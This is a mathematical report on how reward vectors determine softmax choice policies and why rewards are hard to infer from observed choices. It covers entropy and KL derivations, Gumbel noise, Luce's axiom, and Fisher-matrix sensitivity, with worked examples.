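# How reward functions determine softmax policies, and why rewards are hard to infer from choices

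## How does a reward vector define a softmax policy?

A softmax policy chooses at random among a set of actions, with each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Several fields arrived at this rule separately. Physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution, economists call it the multinomial logit model, and psychologists call it the Luce choice rule. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, point out that anyone who runs a logistic regression on choice data implicitly assumes it. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards.

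Researchers use the softmax rule to turn rewards into behaviour. They also use it for reward inference, which means working out which rewards would make a person's observed choices likely. Inference can be hard even though the map from rewards to policies is smooth and can be inverted exactly, up to an added constant. The same change in a reward can shift behaviour a lot in one place and hardly at all in another, and where behaviour hardly shifts, an observer needs many choices to detect the change. All of this follows from the formula, so the formula and the arguments for it come first.

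### The formula

Let a chooser face n actions, for instance n dishes on a lunch menu. A policy π is a probability distribution over them: π(a) is the probability of picking action a, and the n probabilities add up to one. A reward vector r is a list of n numbers, one per action, which measure how much the chooser values each. The softmax policy for r is

π(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ_b exp(β r(b)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over every action on the menu. The number β is the inverse temperature, a name left over from physics. It is zero or positive, and it sets how strongly choices follow reward.

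If three actions have rewards 2, 1 and 0, then at β = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The chooser picks the best action 87% of the time at β = 2 and 51% of the time at β = 0.5.

Dividing one action's probability by another's cancels the denominator:

π(a) / π(b) = exp(β (r(a) − r(b))).

The odds between two actions therefore depend only on the scaled gap, which is the difference between their rewards multiplied by β. The other available actions do not affect these odds. With only two actions and a scaled gap d between them, the formula reduces to the logistic curve, π(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

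| Scaled gap | Probability of the better action | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 20 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 148 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,026 to 1 |

Widening the reward gap between two actions from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the probability of the better action, while widening it from 5 to 10 adds less than one point.

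At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the chooser picks uniformly, whatever the rewards. As β grows without limit, so does the difference in scaled reward between the best action and each worse one, and the probability of the best action tends to 1. If several actions tie for best, they share that probability equally. How fast this happens depends on the gaps between the rewards. With rewards of 1 and 0, the better action has a probability of 99.3% at β = 5, but with rewards of 1 and 0.99, it reaches that probability only at β = 500.

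### Reward plus entropy

A chooser who only wants a high expected reward has no reason to randomise. Expected reward, Σ π(a) r(a), is linear in the probabilities, and a linear function on the set of probability distributions always has a maximum at a corner, where one action has probability 1. Some deterministic policy is therefore always optimal, which Ortega and Lee (2014) count among the basic properties of expected utility in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*.

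To get randomness out of a maximiser, one has to add a term that favours it. The usual term is Shannon entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one action has all the probability and log n when all n actions are equally likely. Suppose the chooser maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) + (1/β) H(π).

Raising π(a) slightly changes the total, expected reward plus 1/β times entropy, at the rate r(a) − (1/β)(log π(a) + 1). At the maximum this rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise moving a little probability from a low-rate action to a high-rate one would increase the total. Hence log π(a) = β r(a) + constant. Taking exponentials gives the softmax formula, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The rate grows without limit as π(a) approaches zero, so every action has nonzero probability at the maximum, and there is only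 one maximum because the total is strictly concave in π. The coefficient 1/β is the amount of reward the chooser will give up for one more unit of entropy.

The maximum total is (1/β) log Σ exp(β r(a)), known as the log-sum-exp. It is a smoothed version of the largest reward, never below it and at most (log n)/β above it. In the three-action example at β = 1, the softmax policy has an expected reward of 1.575 and an entropy of 0.832, for a total of 2.408. Always taking the best action would give a total of 2, and choosing uniformly would give 2.099. These bounds imply that a softmax chooser's expected reward falls short of the best available reward by at most (log n)/β, and Pitis shows that raising β never lowers that expected reward.

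Softmax policies also arise without assuming that the chooser values entropy. The expected reward can be fixed at any level between the unweighted average of the actions' rewards and the highest reward. Among all policies with that expected reward, the one with the highest entropy is a softmax policy, with β chosen to match that level. Softmax then describes a chooser when the observer knows only how well they do on average.

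On its own, this argument does not establish much. Ortega and Lee remark that for any policy, one can engineer an objective that the policy maximises. The result depends on the choice of Shannon entropy, since other measures of spread give other policies, including some that assign exactly zero probability to poor actions. Preferring Shannon entropy therefore requires a separate justification.

### KL divergence and the reference policy

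The entropy term has a close relative that compares two policies. Suppose that choices really come from a distribution p, while an observer also considers a rival distribution q. When the observer sees action a, the quantity log(p(a)/q(a)) measures how far this one observation favours p over q. It is positive if a is more likely under p and negative if a is more likely under q. Its average, over choices that really do come from p, is the KL divergence:

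KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)).

KL divergence is the average evidence per observation for the true distribution p against a rival q. It is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same.

Suppose a chooser faces two actions with a scaled gap of 1, so that p is (0.731, 0.269), and the rival hypothesis is a coin flip, (0.5, 0.5). The observer gains log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380 nats of evidence against the coin flip when the chooser picks the better action, and loses 0.620 nats when the chooser picks the worse one. The average is 0.731 × 0.380 − 0.269 × 0.620 = 0.111 nats per choice. Evidence from independent choices adds up, so 27 choices yield about 3 nats on average, a likelihood ratio of roughly 20 to 1. If the coin flip is the truth and the softmax chooser is the rival, the average is 0.120 nats per choice instead of 0.111.

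KL divergence also measures how far any policy q falls short of the maximum total of reward and entropy. The shortfall is exactly (1/β) KL(q‖π), where π is the softmax policy. In the three-action example, the uniform policy scored 2.099 and the softmax policy scored 2.408. The difference, 0.309, is the KL divergence of the uniform policy from the softmax policy.

Now replace the entropy bonus by a penalty for departing from some fixed reference policy π₀, and let the chooser maximise

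Σ π(a) r(a) − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀).

The calculation goes through as before, with log π(a) − log π₀(a) in the place of log π(a), and the result is

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(β r(a)) / Σ_b π₀(b) exp(β r(b)).

If π₀ is uniform, the penalty equals log n minus the entropy, up to the factor 1/β, and the policy is the ordinary softmax. If π₀ gives an action zero probability, the policy does too, however large the action's finite reward.

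Ortega and Lee use this form to model bounded rationality, or decision-making with limited resources. The reference policy π₀ is what the agent would do without deliberating, and the KL term penalizes the information processing needed to do something else. The agent follows π₀ when β is near zero, takes the best action when β is large and positive, and takes the worst when β is large and negative. They also prove that an agent with this objective behaves as if it were playing against an imaginary opponent. The agent commits to a policy, and the opponent then subtracts an amount from each action's reward, incurring a penalty that rises exponentially with that amount. The opponent's best response is to subtract the most where the policy exceeds the reference policy by the largest factor, and at the solution every action has the same net reward. Spreading choices across actions hedges against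 this opponent, which is a reason for randomness that an entropy bonus alone doesn't provide.

The reference-policy form has become common in machine learning. Pitis notes that it is the form used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's preferences. Some papers in that literature write β for the coefficient of the KL term, which is 1/β in this report.

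### Picking the best after adding noise

Choices can also be random when the chooser always picks the option with the highest value, if the values themselves vary randomly. Economists call this a random utility model. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of models of choice among discrete options, McFadden (1976) traces the idea to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people draw a random scale of values each time they choose and pick the option that ranks highest on it. Thurstone used normally distributed noise, which leads to the probit model when there are two options. With more options, normal noise gives no convenient formula, and McFadden judged a flexible version of the model impractical for standard estimation routines beyond four alternatives.

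Gumbel noise removes the problem. A standard Gumbel variable g has P(g ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−t)), and its density is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right. (McFadden's survey calls this distribution Weibull, but the formula in his footnote is the same.) If the chooser adds independent standard Gumbel noise g(a) to β r(a) for every action and picks the action with the largest total, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training language models, gives a proof short enough to follow here.

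Suppose the noise on action a is g. Action a scores higher than action b if the noise on b is below g + β(r(a) − r(b)), which has probability exp(−exp(−g) × exp(β(r(b) − r(a)))). Because the noises are independent, the probability that a scores higher than all the other actions is the product of these terms, exp(−K exp(−g)), where K is the sum of exp(β(r(b) − r(a))) over every other action b. The probability of choosing a is the average of this product over g, whose density is exp(−g) exp(−exp(−g)). Substituting u = exp(−g) turns the average into the integral of exp(−u(1 + K)) over u from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + K). Multiplying top and bottom by exp(β r(a)) gives the softmax formula.

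Dividing the noisy values by β does not change which is largest, so one can equally say that the chooser adds noise of size 1/β to the true rewards (the standard deviation is about 1.28/β). A larger β then means smaller unobserved influences on the choice. As *A∗ Sampling* (2014) explains, the largest noisy value itself follows a Gumbel distribution, centred on the log-sum-exp, and is independent of which action attained it. The log-sum-exp is therefore the average noisy value of the chosen action, up to a constant of about 0.577/β.

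The Gumbel distribution's distinctive property is that the largest of k independent Gumbel variables is another Gumbel variable, shifted right by log k. McFadden reports that independent, identically distributed noise produces the Luce choice rule if and only if it is Gumbel. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, adds that other noise distributions can produce the same choice probabilities in pairwise comparisons, because only the difference between the two noises matters. When there are three options at a time, only Gumbel noise produces these probabilities.

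Random utility can also describe a population's choices. McFadden observes that one person who draws new tastes for each choice is formally the same as a population of people with fixed but differing tastes, from which the experimenter draws one person per choice. If 73% of the recorded choices go one way, an observer cannot tell from the records alone whether they come from one person whose tastes vary or from many people whose tastes differ. If they come from one person, the inferred reward is what that person values on average, but if they come from a population, it is a summary that may not describe anyone in it.

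*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) notes that the Gumbel construction works unchanged on any subset of the options. If some options are removed, the chooser picks among the rest by softmax with the same rewards. Other kinds of noise lack this property. Pitis gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a guess at each action's value from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest guess. Suppose action a is equally likely to be worth 2 or 5, and action b is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. Between these two, the agent picks a three times as often as b. If an action c worth exactly 3 is added, the agent picks a only twice as often as b, because it now picks c when it draws 2 for a and 0 for b.

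### Luce's axiom

McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that his models were based on the psychological work of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce had derived the formula from a condition on observed choice probabilities, without assuming noise or maximisation. Under this condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the odds between two options must be the same on every menu that contains both. A diner who picks soup over salad two times out of three when those are the only options must still pick soup twice as often as salad when the menu also has pasta. In Alós-Ferrer and Mihm's exact statement, the probability of picking a from a menu M equals the probability of picking a from a smaller menu M′ inside M, times the probability that a choice from M is in M′.

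The formula follows from the axiom if every option has some chance of being chosen. Fix one option as a baseline and let v(a) be the odds of choosing a over it. By the axiom, these odds are the same on every menu. The probabilities on any menu are therefore proportional to v, so π(a) = v(a)/Σ_b v(b). Setting r(a) = (1/β) log v(a) turns this into the softmax formula.

The exponential in this derivation is only notation, since every positive number is the exponential of some other number. The "rewards" are just the logarithms of the odds. Data can still refute the axiom itself. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm give the example of somebody who picks a over d more often than they pick b over d, but who picks b more often than a from the menu of a, b and c. No assignment of rewards fits both patterns. Their general test applies to any collection of menus. It takes a cycle of options in which each neighbouring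 pair shares a menu, and compares the product of the choice probabilities in one direction round the cycle with the product in the other direction. The data fit Luce's rule if and only if the two products are equal for every such cycle. Choices from a single menu of two options cannot fail this test.

Pitis derives a stronger result from the axiom by starting from rewards that already have a meaning. Expected utility theory measures the value of an outcome by the gambles an agent would accept, which makes the sizes of differences in value meaningful. Pitis then requires that the ratio of two actions' probabilities depend only on the difference between their rewards, through the same function ψ for every pair, and that a better action always get a higher probability. With three actions, the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c must equal the odds of a against c. So ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂)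 = ψ(d₁ + d₂) for all reward differences d₁ and d₂, and the only increasing functions with this property are ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0. Pitis thus derives the exponential instead of assuming it. The argument needs a third action because with only two, the equation never arises, and a probit chooser meets the requirements too.

The theorem also covers the entropy bonus, which had looked inconsistent with expected utility theory. Under that theory, a lottery is worth the average of its prizes, but a softmax chooser's objective exceeds the average by (1/β)H(π). Pitis applies the averaging rule only to lotteries that the environment imposes. When the agent itself chooses, the menu can be worth more than a fixed lottery with the same odds, and the surplus is the value of having the choice. To determine the size of the surplus, he adds the axiom that the probability of picking an action depends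 only on how much value the menu would lose without it. Building a three-action menu in two different orders must give the same total value, which forces the loss from removing action a to be −(1/β) log(1 − π(a)). Removing an action that the agent picks half the time lowers the menu's value by 0.693/β, and removing one that it picks 1% of the time lowers it by 0.010/β. Adding up the contributions of all the actions gives the log-sum-exp, which exceeds the average by the entropy term. His full theorem extends the result to sequences of decisions.

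Pitis acknowledges that the axiom about values is strong and that much of the result depends on it, that the theorem assumes the value of choosing without explaining it, and that no axiom fixes β. These weaknesses have a limited effect on reward inference, because an observer of choices sees probabilities and never the value of a menu. Only the part of the theorem about the policy matters for the inference, and that part relies on Luce's older and better-understood condition.

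Luce wanted to model how people choose, while Pitis uses the axiom to prescribe how artificial agents should choose. He finds it compelling when the actions are independent of one another. A designer can then add or remove actions without recalibrating the preferences among the rest. A common alternative, which takes the best action most of the time and a uniformly random one otherwise, lacks this property. If the random step happens 10% of the time, the odds of the best action against a given other one are 19 to 1 with two actions and 28 to 1 with three. Pitis suggests checking whether the log odds between two fixed actions change as other actions are added or removed. He advises against softmax when some actions are near-duplicates. Given eleven equally good responses from a language model, ten of them paraphrases of each other, a softmax policy puts about 91% of its probability on the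 paraphrases. Economists have argued since 1960 that people also break the axiom when options resemble each other.

The entropy and noise arguments for softmax are not independent of Luce's axiom. With three or more options, Gumbel noise is the only kind of independent noise that satisfies the axiom. Something similar holds for Shannon entropy. Pitis tested this numerically on the Tsallis entropies, a one-parameter family that includes Shannon's. He fixed the values of two actions, drew the values of the others at random 500 times, and measured how much the log odds of the fixed pair varied. The variation was zero only for Shannon entropy. He also cites a proof by Fudenberg and colleagues that, within a broad class of additive bonuses, only Shannon entropy satisfies the axiom. So anyone who doubts the axiom in some application has reason to doubt the other two arguments there as well.

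### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula and solving for the reward gives

r(a) = (1/β) log π(a) + c,

where c is the same for all actions. Somebody who observes the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and who knows that β = 1, takes logarithms to get −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. Adding 2.408 recovers the rewards 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example. But adding any other number gives a reward vector that fits equally well.

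Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. Choices from one menu therefore reveal only the differences between rewards, not whether the chooser likes or detests everything on the menu. With n actions there are n − 1 independent differences, which is also the number of independent probabilities in a policy. Common conventions for fixing the constant include giving one action a reward of zero and making the rewards sum to zero.

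Choices from several menus determine rewards only up to an additive constant for each group of options linked by shared menus. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove this for arbitrary collections of menus. For example, someone who sees a diner choose between soup and salad, and separately between tea and coffee, can estimate the difference in reward within each pair but cannot tell whether the diner values soup above tea. Choices from a menu that offers both soup and tea would reveal which one the diner values more.

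If β is unknown, the choices also don't determine the scale of the rewards. Only the product of β and r enters the formula, so doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves the policy unchanged. Odds of 7.4 to 1 may come from a reward gap of 2 at β = 1, or from a gap of 1 at β = 2. If one person chooses more consistently than another, they may care more about the difference or simply be less noisy, and we can't tell which from the choices. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right temperature is vacuous until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. An unknown reference policy π₀ leaves even more undetermined. The inverse formula is then r(a) = (1/β) log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + c, and for any finite reward vector, some π₀ makes it fit the observed policy. Sequential problems add further ambiguities.

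Every policy that gives all actions a positive probability is the softmax policy of some reward vector. For a policy π and a fixed positive β, one such vector is r(a) = (1/β) log π(a), because then exp(β r(a)) = π(a), and these probabilities already sum to one. So for a fixed β, each strictly positive policy corresponds to exactly one reward vector, up to an additive constant.

No finite rewards can give an action zero probability under softmax, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. With two actions, a probability of 0.99 for the better one corresponds to a scaled reward gap of 4.6, 0.999 to 6.9 and 0.9999 to 9.2. Each further nine adds about 2.3 to the gap. A softmax policy can therefore come arbitrarily close to a deterministic policy, but it cannot match one with finite rewards. For real data, in which some options go unchosen, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm allow a version of the rule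 that first drops certain options from a menu and then applies Luce's formula to the rest. Under that version, we can't infer from the zeros how far the dropped options lie below the others.

In the extreme case, the chooser always takes the best action. The space of reward vectors then splits into n regions, one for each action that could be best, and every vector inside a region leads to the same deterministic policy. The chooser can pick between actions only on the borders, where two or more tie for best. The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1.9, −50) both lead this chooser to take the first action every time, so an observer could never learn from its choices which vector is right. By contrast, a softmax chooser with β = 1 takes the first action 67% of the time under (2, 1, 0) and 52% of the time under (2, 1.9, −50).

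## How much does the policy change when the reward changes slightly?

A softmax policy changes whenever one action's reward changes relative to the others, but how much it changes depends on the original policy. KL divergence is a natural measure of this change because it is the evidence each observed choice gives, on average, for telling the new policy from the old one. The divergence has an exact formula for softmax policies, and when the reward change is small, it is about half of β² times the variance of the reward change.

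### The exact divergence

Let π be the softmax policy for a reward vector r. Add a change Δ, so that action a now has the reward r(a) + Δ(a), and call the new policy π′. Let Z and Z′ be the denominators in the softmax formulas for π and π′. Dividing one formula by the other and taking logarithms gives

log(π(a)/π′(a)) = log(Z′/Z) − β Δ(a).

Each term of Z′ is exp(β r(a)) times exp(β Δ(a)), and exp(β r(a))/Z is just π(a). So Z′/Z is the average of exp(βΔ) over actions drawn from π. Writing E for averages under π and averaging the log ratio, we get

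KL(π‖π′) = log E[exp(βΔ)] − β E[Δ] = log E[exp(β(Δ − E[Δ]))].

This holds for changes of any size. For example, if two actions have equal rewards, β = 1, and one reward rises by 1, the average of exp(Δ) is (1 + 2.718)/2 = 1.859, and its logarithm is 0.620. Subtracting the average change of 0.5 leaves 0.120 nats, the same figure found earlier for a true coin flip against a rival softmax chooser with a gap of 1.

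The new policy is proportional to π(a) exp(β Δ(a)). This is the reference-policy formula with π as the reference and Δ as the reward, so the same expression measures how far a chooser moves from a reference policy when given a reward. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives it in that setting for language models in training, though its β is the reciprocal of the β used here.

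There is also a geometric way to see the formula. Write V(r) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β r(a)) for the log-sum-exp, the smoothed maximum of the rewards. If the reward of action a rises by a tiny amount, V rises by π(a) times that amount, so the probabilities are the slopes of V. A tangent plane at r predicts that the change Δ will raise V by Σ π(a) Δ(a), which is E[Δ]. The true rise is at least as large, because V is convex and never dips below its tangents. Multiplying the difference by β gives exactly the KL divergence:

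KL(π‖π′) = β (V(r + Δ) − V(r) − E[Δ]).

Mathematicians call this kind of gap a Bregman divergence. The gap is small when the chooser has a clear favourite, which is why such a chooser reacts so little. In that case V almost equals the favourite action's reward, which is a linear function of r, and a linear function coincides with its tangent.

### Half of β² times the variance

Let X = Δ − E[Δ] be the part of the change that departs from its average. For small changes, the exponential series gives

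E[exp(βX)] = 1 + β² E[X²]/2 + β³ E[X³]/6 + …

There is no linear term because X averages to zero. The logarithm of 1 + u is close to u when u is small, and E[X²] is the variance of Δ under π, so

KL(π‖π′) ≈ ½ β² Var(Δ).

The next correction is β³ E[X³]/6, which is positive if Δ has a long upper tail under π and negative if it has a long lower tail.

The variance here weights each action by its probability under the current policy. It can also be written as a sum over pairs of actions, a form that *Exponential Weights Algorithms for Selective Learning* (2021) uses for the second derivative of the log-sum-exp:

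Var(Δ) = Σ π(a) π(b) (Δ(a) − Δ(b))², with each pair counted once.

A reward change thus moves the policy only to the extent that it changes the difference in reward between two actions that both have appreciable probability. If only one action's reward changes, by δ, the variance of the reward change under the policy is π(a)(1 − π(a)) δ². This is largest when the action has probability one half, and goes to zero as the action becomes very rare or nearly certain.

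Raising β increases the factor β², but a high β also concentrates the policy, which reduces the variance, so a more consistent chooser isn't always more sensitive to its rewards. Suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0. At β = 1, β² π(a)(1 − π(a)) is 0.197. It rises to a peak of 0.439 at about β = 2.4 and then falls, reaching 0.0045 at β = 10. The policy hardly responds to a small change in the reward gap when the chooser is very noisy or very consistent.

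### An example with three actions

Suppose β = 1 and actions A, B and C have rewards 0, −1 and −5. Their exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.0067, so the probabilities are 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. The table shows how the probabilities change when one reward rises by 0.5 and the others stay the same.

| Action raised by 0.5 | Probability before | Probability after | ½ β² Var(Δ) | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
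| A | 0.727 | 0.815 | 0.0248 | 0.0228 |
| B | 0.268 | 0.376 | 0.0245 | 0.0263 |
| C | 0.0049 | 0.0081 | 0.00061 | 0.00072 |

Raising B's reward changes the policy about 40 times as much as raising C's by the variance formula, and 36 times as much by the exact one. C's probability grows more in relative terms, by nearly two thirds compared with 40% for B. But a chooser takes C less than once in a hundred choices under either policy, so most choices give almost no evidence about C's reward.

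Raising A's reward changes the policy by nearly the same amount as raising B's, although A is almost three times as likely to be chosen. Together, A and B account for more than 99% of choices, so raising the reward of either one mostly shifts probability from the other.

Whether the variance formula gives too high or too low an estimate depends on the sign of Δ's skewness. For B and C, the raised reward belongs to an action chosen less than half the time, so Δ has a long upper tail and the estimate is too low. For A, the skewness is negative and the estimate is too high. Adding the correction β³ E[X³]/6 brings the estimates to 0.0229, 0.0264 and 0.00071.

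*Online Difficulty Filtering* uses the variance to choose training problems. A language model tries a mathematics problem and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If it solves the problem a fraction p of the time, the reward has variance p(1 − p), so problems it solves about half the time allow the largest policy change. Training a 3-billion-parameter model only on problems with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks to 30.1%, from 26.3% with no filter. Filtering raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 39.6% to 41.8%. These gains fit the theory but are only indirect evidence about the size of policy changes. The paper also presents half the variance as a lower bound on the divergence, which does not always hold. With p = 0.9 and a scaled reward of 1, half the variance is 0.045 but the exact divergence is 0.035.

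### The Fisher matrix

With several rewards changing at once, it helps to collect the variances and covariances into a matrix:

F = β² (diag(π) − ππᵀ).

Here diag(π) is the matrix with the action probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ππᵀ has π(a)π(b) in row a and column b. So F has β² π(a)(1 − π(a)) on the diagonal and −β² π(a)π(b) off it. Multiplying out gives ΔᵀFΔ = β² Var(Δ), and hence

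KL(π‖π′) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

Statisticians call F the Fisher matrix. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence at zero difference (van Heeswijk, 2022, *Natural Policy Gradients In Reinforcement Learning Explained*). The divergence has its minimum value, zero, at that point, so its first derivatives are also zero and the second derivatives give the leading term for small differences.

The Fisher matrix converts distance in the parameters into distance between distributions. Van Heeswijk uses normal distributions to show why this is needed. Moving the mean from 0 to 1 changes the parameter by the same amount whether the standard deviation is 0.3 or 3, but the two narrow distributions barely overlap (a KL divergence of 5.6 nats), while the two wide ones are almost alike (0.056 nats). For softmax policies, the parameters are the rewards.

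Every row of F sums to zero, since π(a) − π(a) Σ_b π(b) = 0. If Δ is the same for every action, then FΔ and the curvature in that direction are both zero. Raykov and Veiga (2026), in *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets*, attribute this to the fact that adding the same constant to every action's reward doesn't change the softmax policy. The curvature in every other direction is positive if every action has positive probability, though it can be extremely small.

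To first order, π(a) changes by β π(a)(Δ(a) − E[Δ]), which is entry a of FΔ/β. An action gains probability if its reward rises by more than the average under the current policy, and the gain is proportional to both this difference and the action's current probability.

Machine-learning researchers use F to keep training steps from changing a policy too much. *VERPO* (2026), a method for training language models, treats the model's token scores as the rewards of a softmax policy. It gives a proposed correction u to those scores more weight if u agrees with the task reward, and less if u would change the policy a lot, as measured by its Fisher cost, uᵀ(diag(π) − ππᵀ)u.

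### Sensitive and insensitive directions

The eigenvalues of F measure how sensitive the policy is to reward changes in different directions. If Δ has length ε and points along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, the divergence is about ½ μ ε². Each eigenvalue of F is β² times an eigenvalue of diag(π) − ππᵀ, which depends only on the action probabilities.

Suppose that the probabilities are all different. Let v be an eigenvector of diag(π) − ππᵀ with eigenvalue λ, and let m be the average of v under π. Then π(a)v(a) − π(a)m = λ v(a) for each action, so v(a) = m π(a)/(π(a) − λ). Averaging both sides under π and cancelling m gives

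Σ π(a)²/(π(a) − λ) = 1.

As λ increases between each pair of neighbouring probabilities, the sum on the left rises from minus infinity to plus infinity, so it equals 1 exactly once. Below the smallest probability, it equals 1 only at λ = 0, where it reduces to the sum of the probabilities. Above the largest probability, it is negative, so it never equals 1. There is therefore one eigenvalue at zero, for constant changes in reward, and one between each pair of neighbouring probabilities. If two actions have the same probability, that probability is itself an eigenvalue. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) derives this pattern, called interlacing, from a general matrix theorem that Golub published in 1973.

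The smallest non-zero eigenvalue therefore lies between the two smallest action probabilities. If a menu has two very unlikely actions, some direction of reward change barely affects the policy, however the remaining probability is spread. A single unlikely action also creates such a direction, because raising only its reward gives a variance below that action's probability.

The largest eigenvalue of F is at most β²/2, because no eigenvalue of diag(π) − ππᵀ exceeds ½. For a reward change Δ of length 1, ΔᵀFΔ/β² is the variance of Δ's entries under π. If those entries range from x to y, their variance is at most (y − x)²/4. Since x² + y² is at most 1, (y − x)² is at most 2, so the variance is at most ½. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives essentially this proof.

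Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, shows that ½ is the smallest constant that works. The eigenvalue approaches ½ when two actions split almost all the probability equally. For example, it is very close to ½ when two of ten actions tie for best and the other eight have scaled rewards 20 lower. With more than two actions, it stays below ½ because softmax gives every action some probability. Nair notes that many earlier papers assumed a constant of 1, twice as large as necessary, and that one claimed ¼, which is too small.

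For actions A, B and C, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.0073 and 0.392. The eigenvector for 0.392 raises A and lowers B by almost the same amount, leaving C unchanged. The eigenvector for 0.0073 lowers C by about twice as much as it raises each of A and B. Reward changes of equal length along these two eigenvectors produce divergences that differ by a factor of 54. The factor was only 40 when we raised B and C separately, because neither change points along an eigenvector. About half of the squared length of B's change lies along the 0.392 eigenvector, and about two thirds of C's lies along the 0.0073 eigenvector.

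Small eigenvalues also slow learning. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* analyses an algorithm that adjusts a softmax policy to maximise the sum of reward and entropy. With a suitable step size, each step multiplies the remaining error by the identity matrix minus (diag(π) − ππᵀ). Since the non-zero eigenvalues of diag(π) − ππᵀ are at least as large as the smallest action probability, each step removes at least that fraction of the error. If the rarest action has probability 0.001, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.1% per step.

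### How far the approximation holds

The variance formula uses the curvature at the starting policy, but the curvature changes as the rewards change. To find out how much this matters, let the rewards move in a straight line from r to r + Δ. At a fraction t of the way, the rewards are r + tΔ, and the curvature is c(t) = β² Var_t(Δ), where Var_t is the variance under the policy at that point. Integrating the curvature twice recovers the exact divergence:

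KL(π‖π′) = ∫ (1 − t) c(t) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

If c(t) stayed at its initial value, the integral would be ½ β² Var(Δ). How fast can it change? Its derivative is β³ times the average cubed deviation of Δ from its mean. No deviation can exceed the range of Δ, that is, the largest entry minus the smallest, so the average cubed deviation is at most the range times the variance. Let s be β times the range. Then c(t) grows or shrinks at a proportional rate of at most s, and it stays between c(0) exp(−st) and c(0) exp(st). Putting these limits into the integral shows that the divergence lies between

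β² Var(Δ) (e^(−s) + s − 1)/s² and β² Var(Δ) (e^s − s − 1)/s².

Bach (2009), in *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression*, proved bounds of this form for any convex function whose third derivative along a line is at most a constant times its second. These bounds start from the curvature at the point of interest, whereas the usual analysis of logistic regression had relied on the lowest curvature anywhere in the permitted region. That minimum shrinks exponentially as the region expands to include larger scaled gaps.

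| s (β times the range of Δ) | Lowest possible KL, relative to ½ β² Var(Δ) | Highest possible KL, relative to ½ β² Var(Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 11.4 |

The approximation is accurate to within a few per cent when s is 0.1 and to within a factor of about two when s is 2. By s = 5 it is of little use unless one knows more about the change. Raising the reward of a very rare action brings the divergence close to the upper limit, and lowering that reward brings it close to the lower limit. When action C gained 0.5, the exact divergence was 1.19 times the value from the variance formula, right at the upper limit.

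A harder test is a pair of actions whose scaled gap widens from 10 to 11, so that s = 1. The worse action's probability falls from 0.0000454 to 0.0000167. The variance formula gives a divergence of 0.0000227 nats, about 36% above the exact value of 0.0000167. The bounds are 0.0000167 and 0.0000326. The formula's accuracy depends on the size of the scaled reward change, so it can be inaccurate even when the divergence is tiny.

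Still, an error of 36% is small next to the differences between starting points. Widening the gap from 0 to 1 gives a divergence of 0.120 nats, about 7,200 times as much as widening it from 10 to 11. Using the curvature at a gap of zero to estimate the divergence at a gap of 10 would therefore give an answer that is wrong by a factor of several thousand.

For large changes, simpler bounds are more useful. Under any policy, the variance of Δ is at most a quarter of its squared range, so c(t) is at most s²/4 for every t and the divergence is at most s²/8. The divergence is also at most s, because log E[exp(βΔ)] cannot exceed β times the largest entry of Δ. The divergence can therefore grow in proportion to a large reward change, but it doesn't have to.

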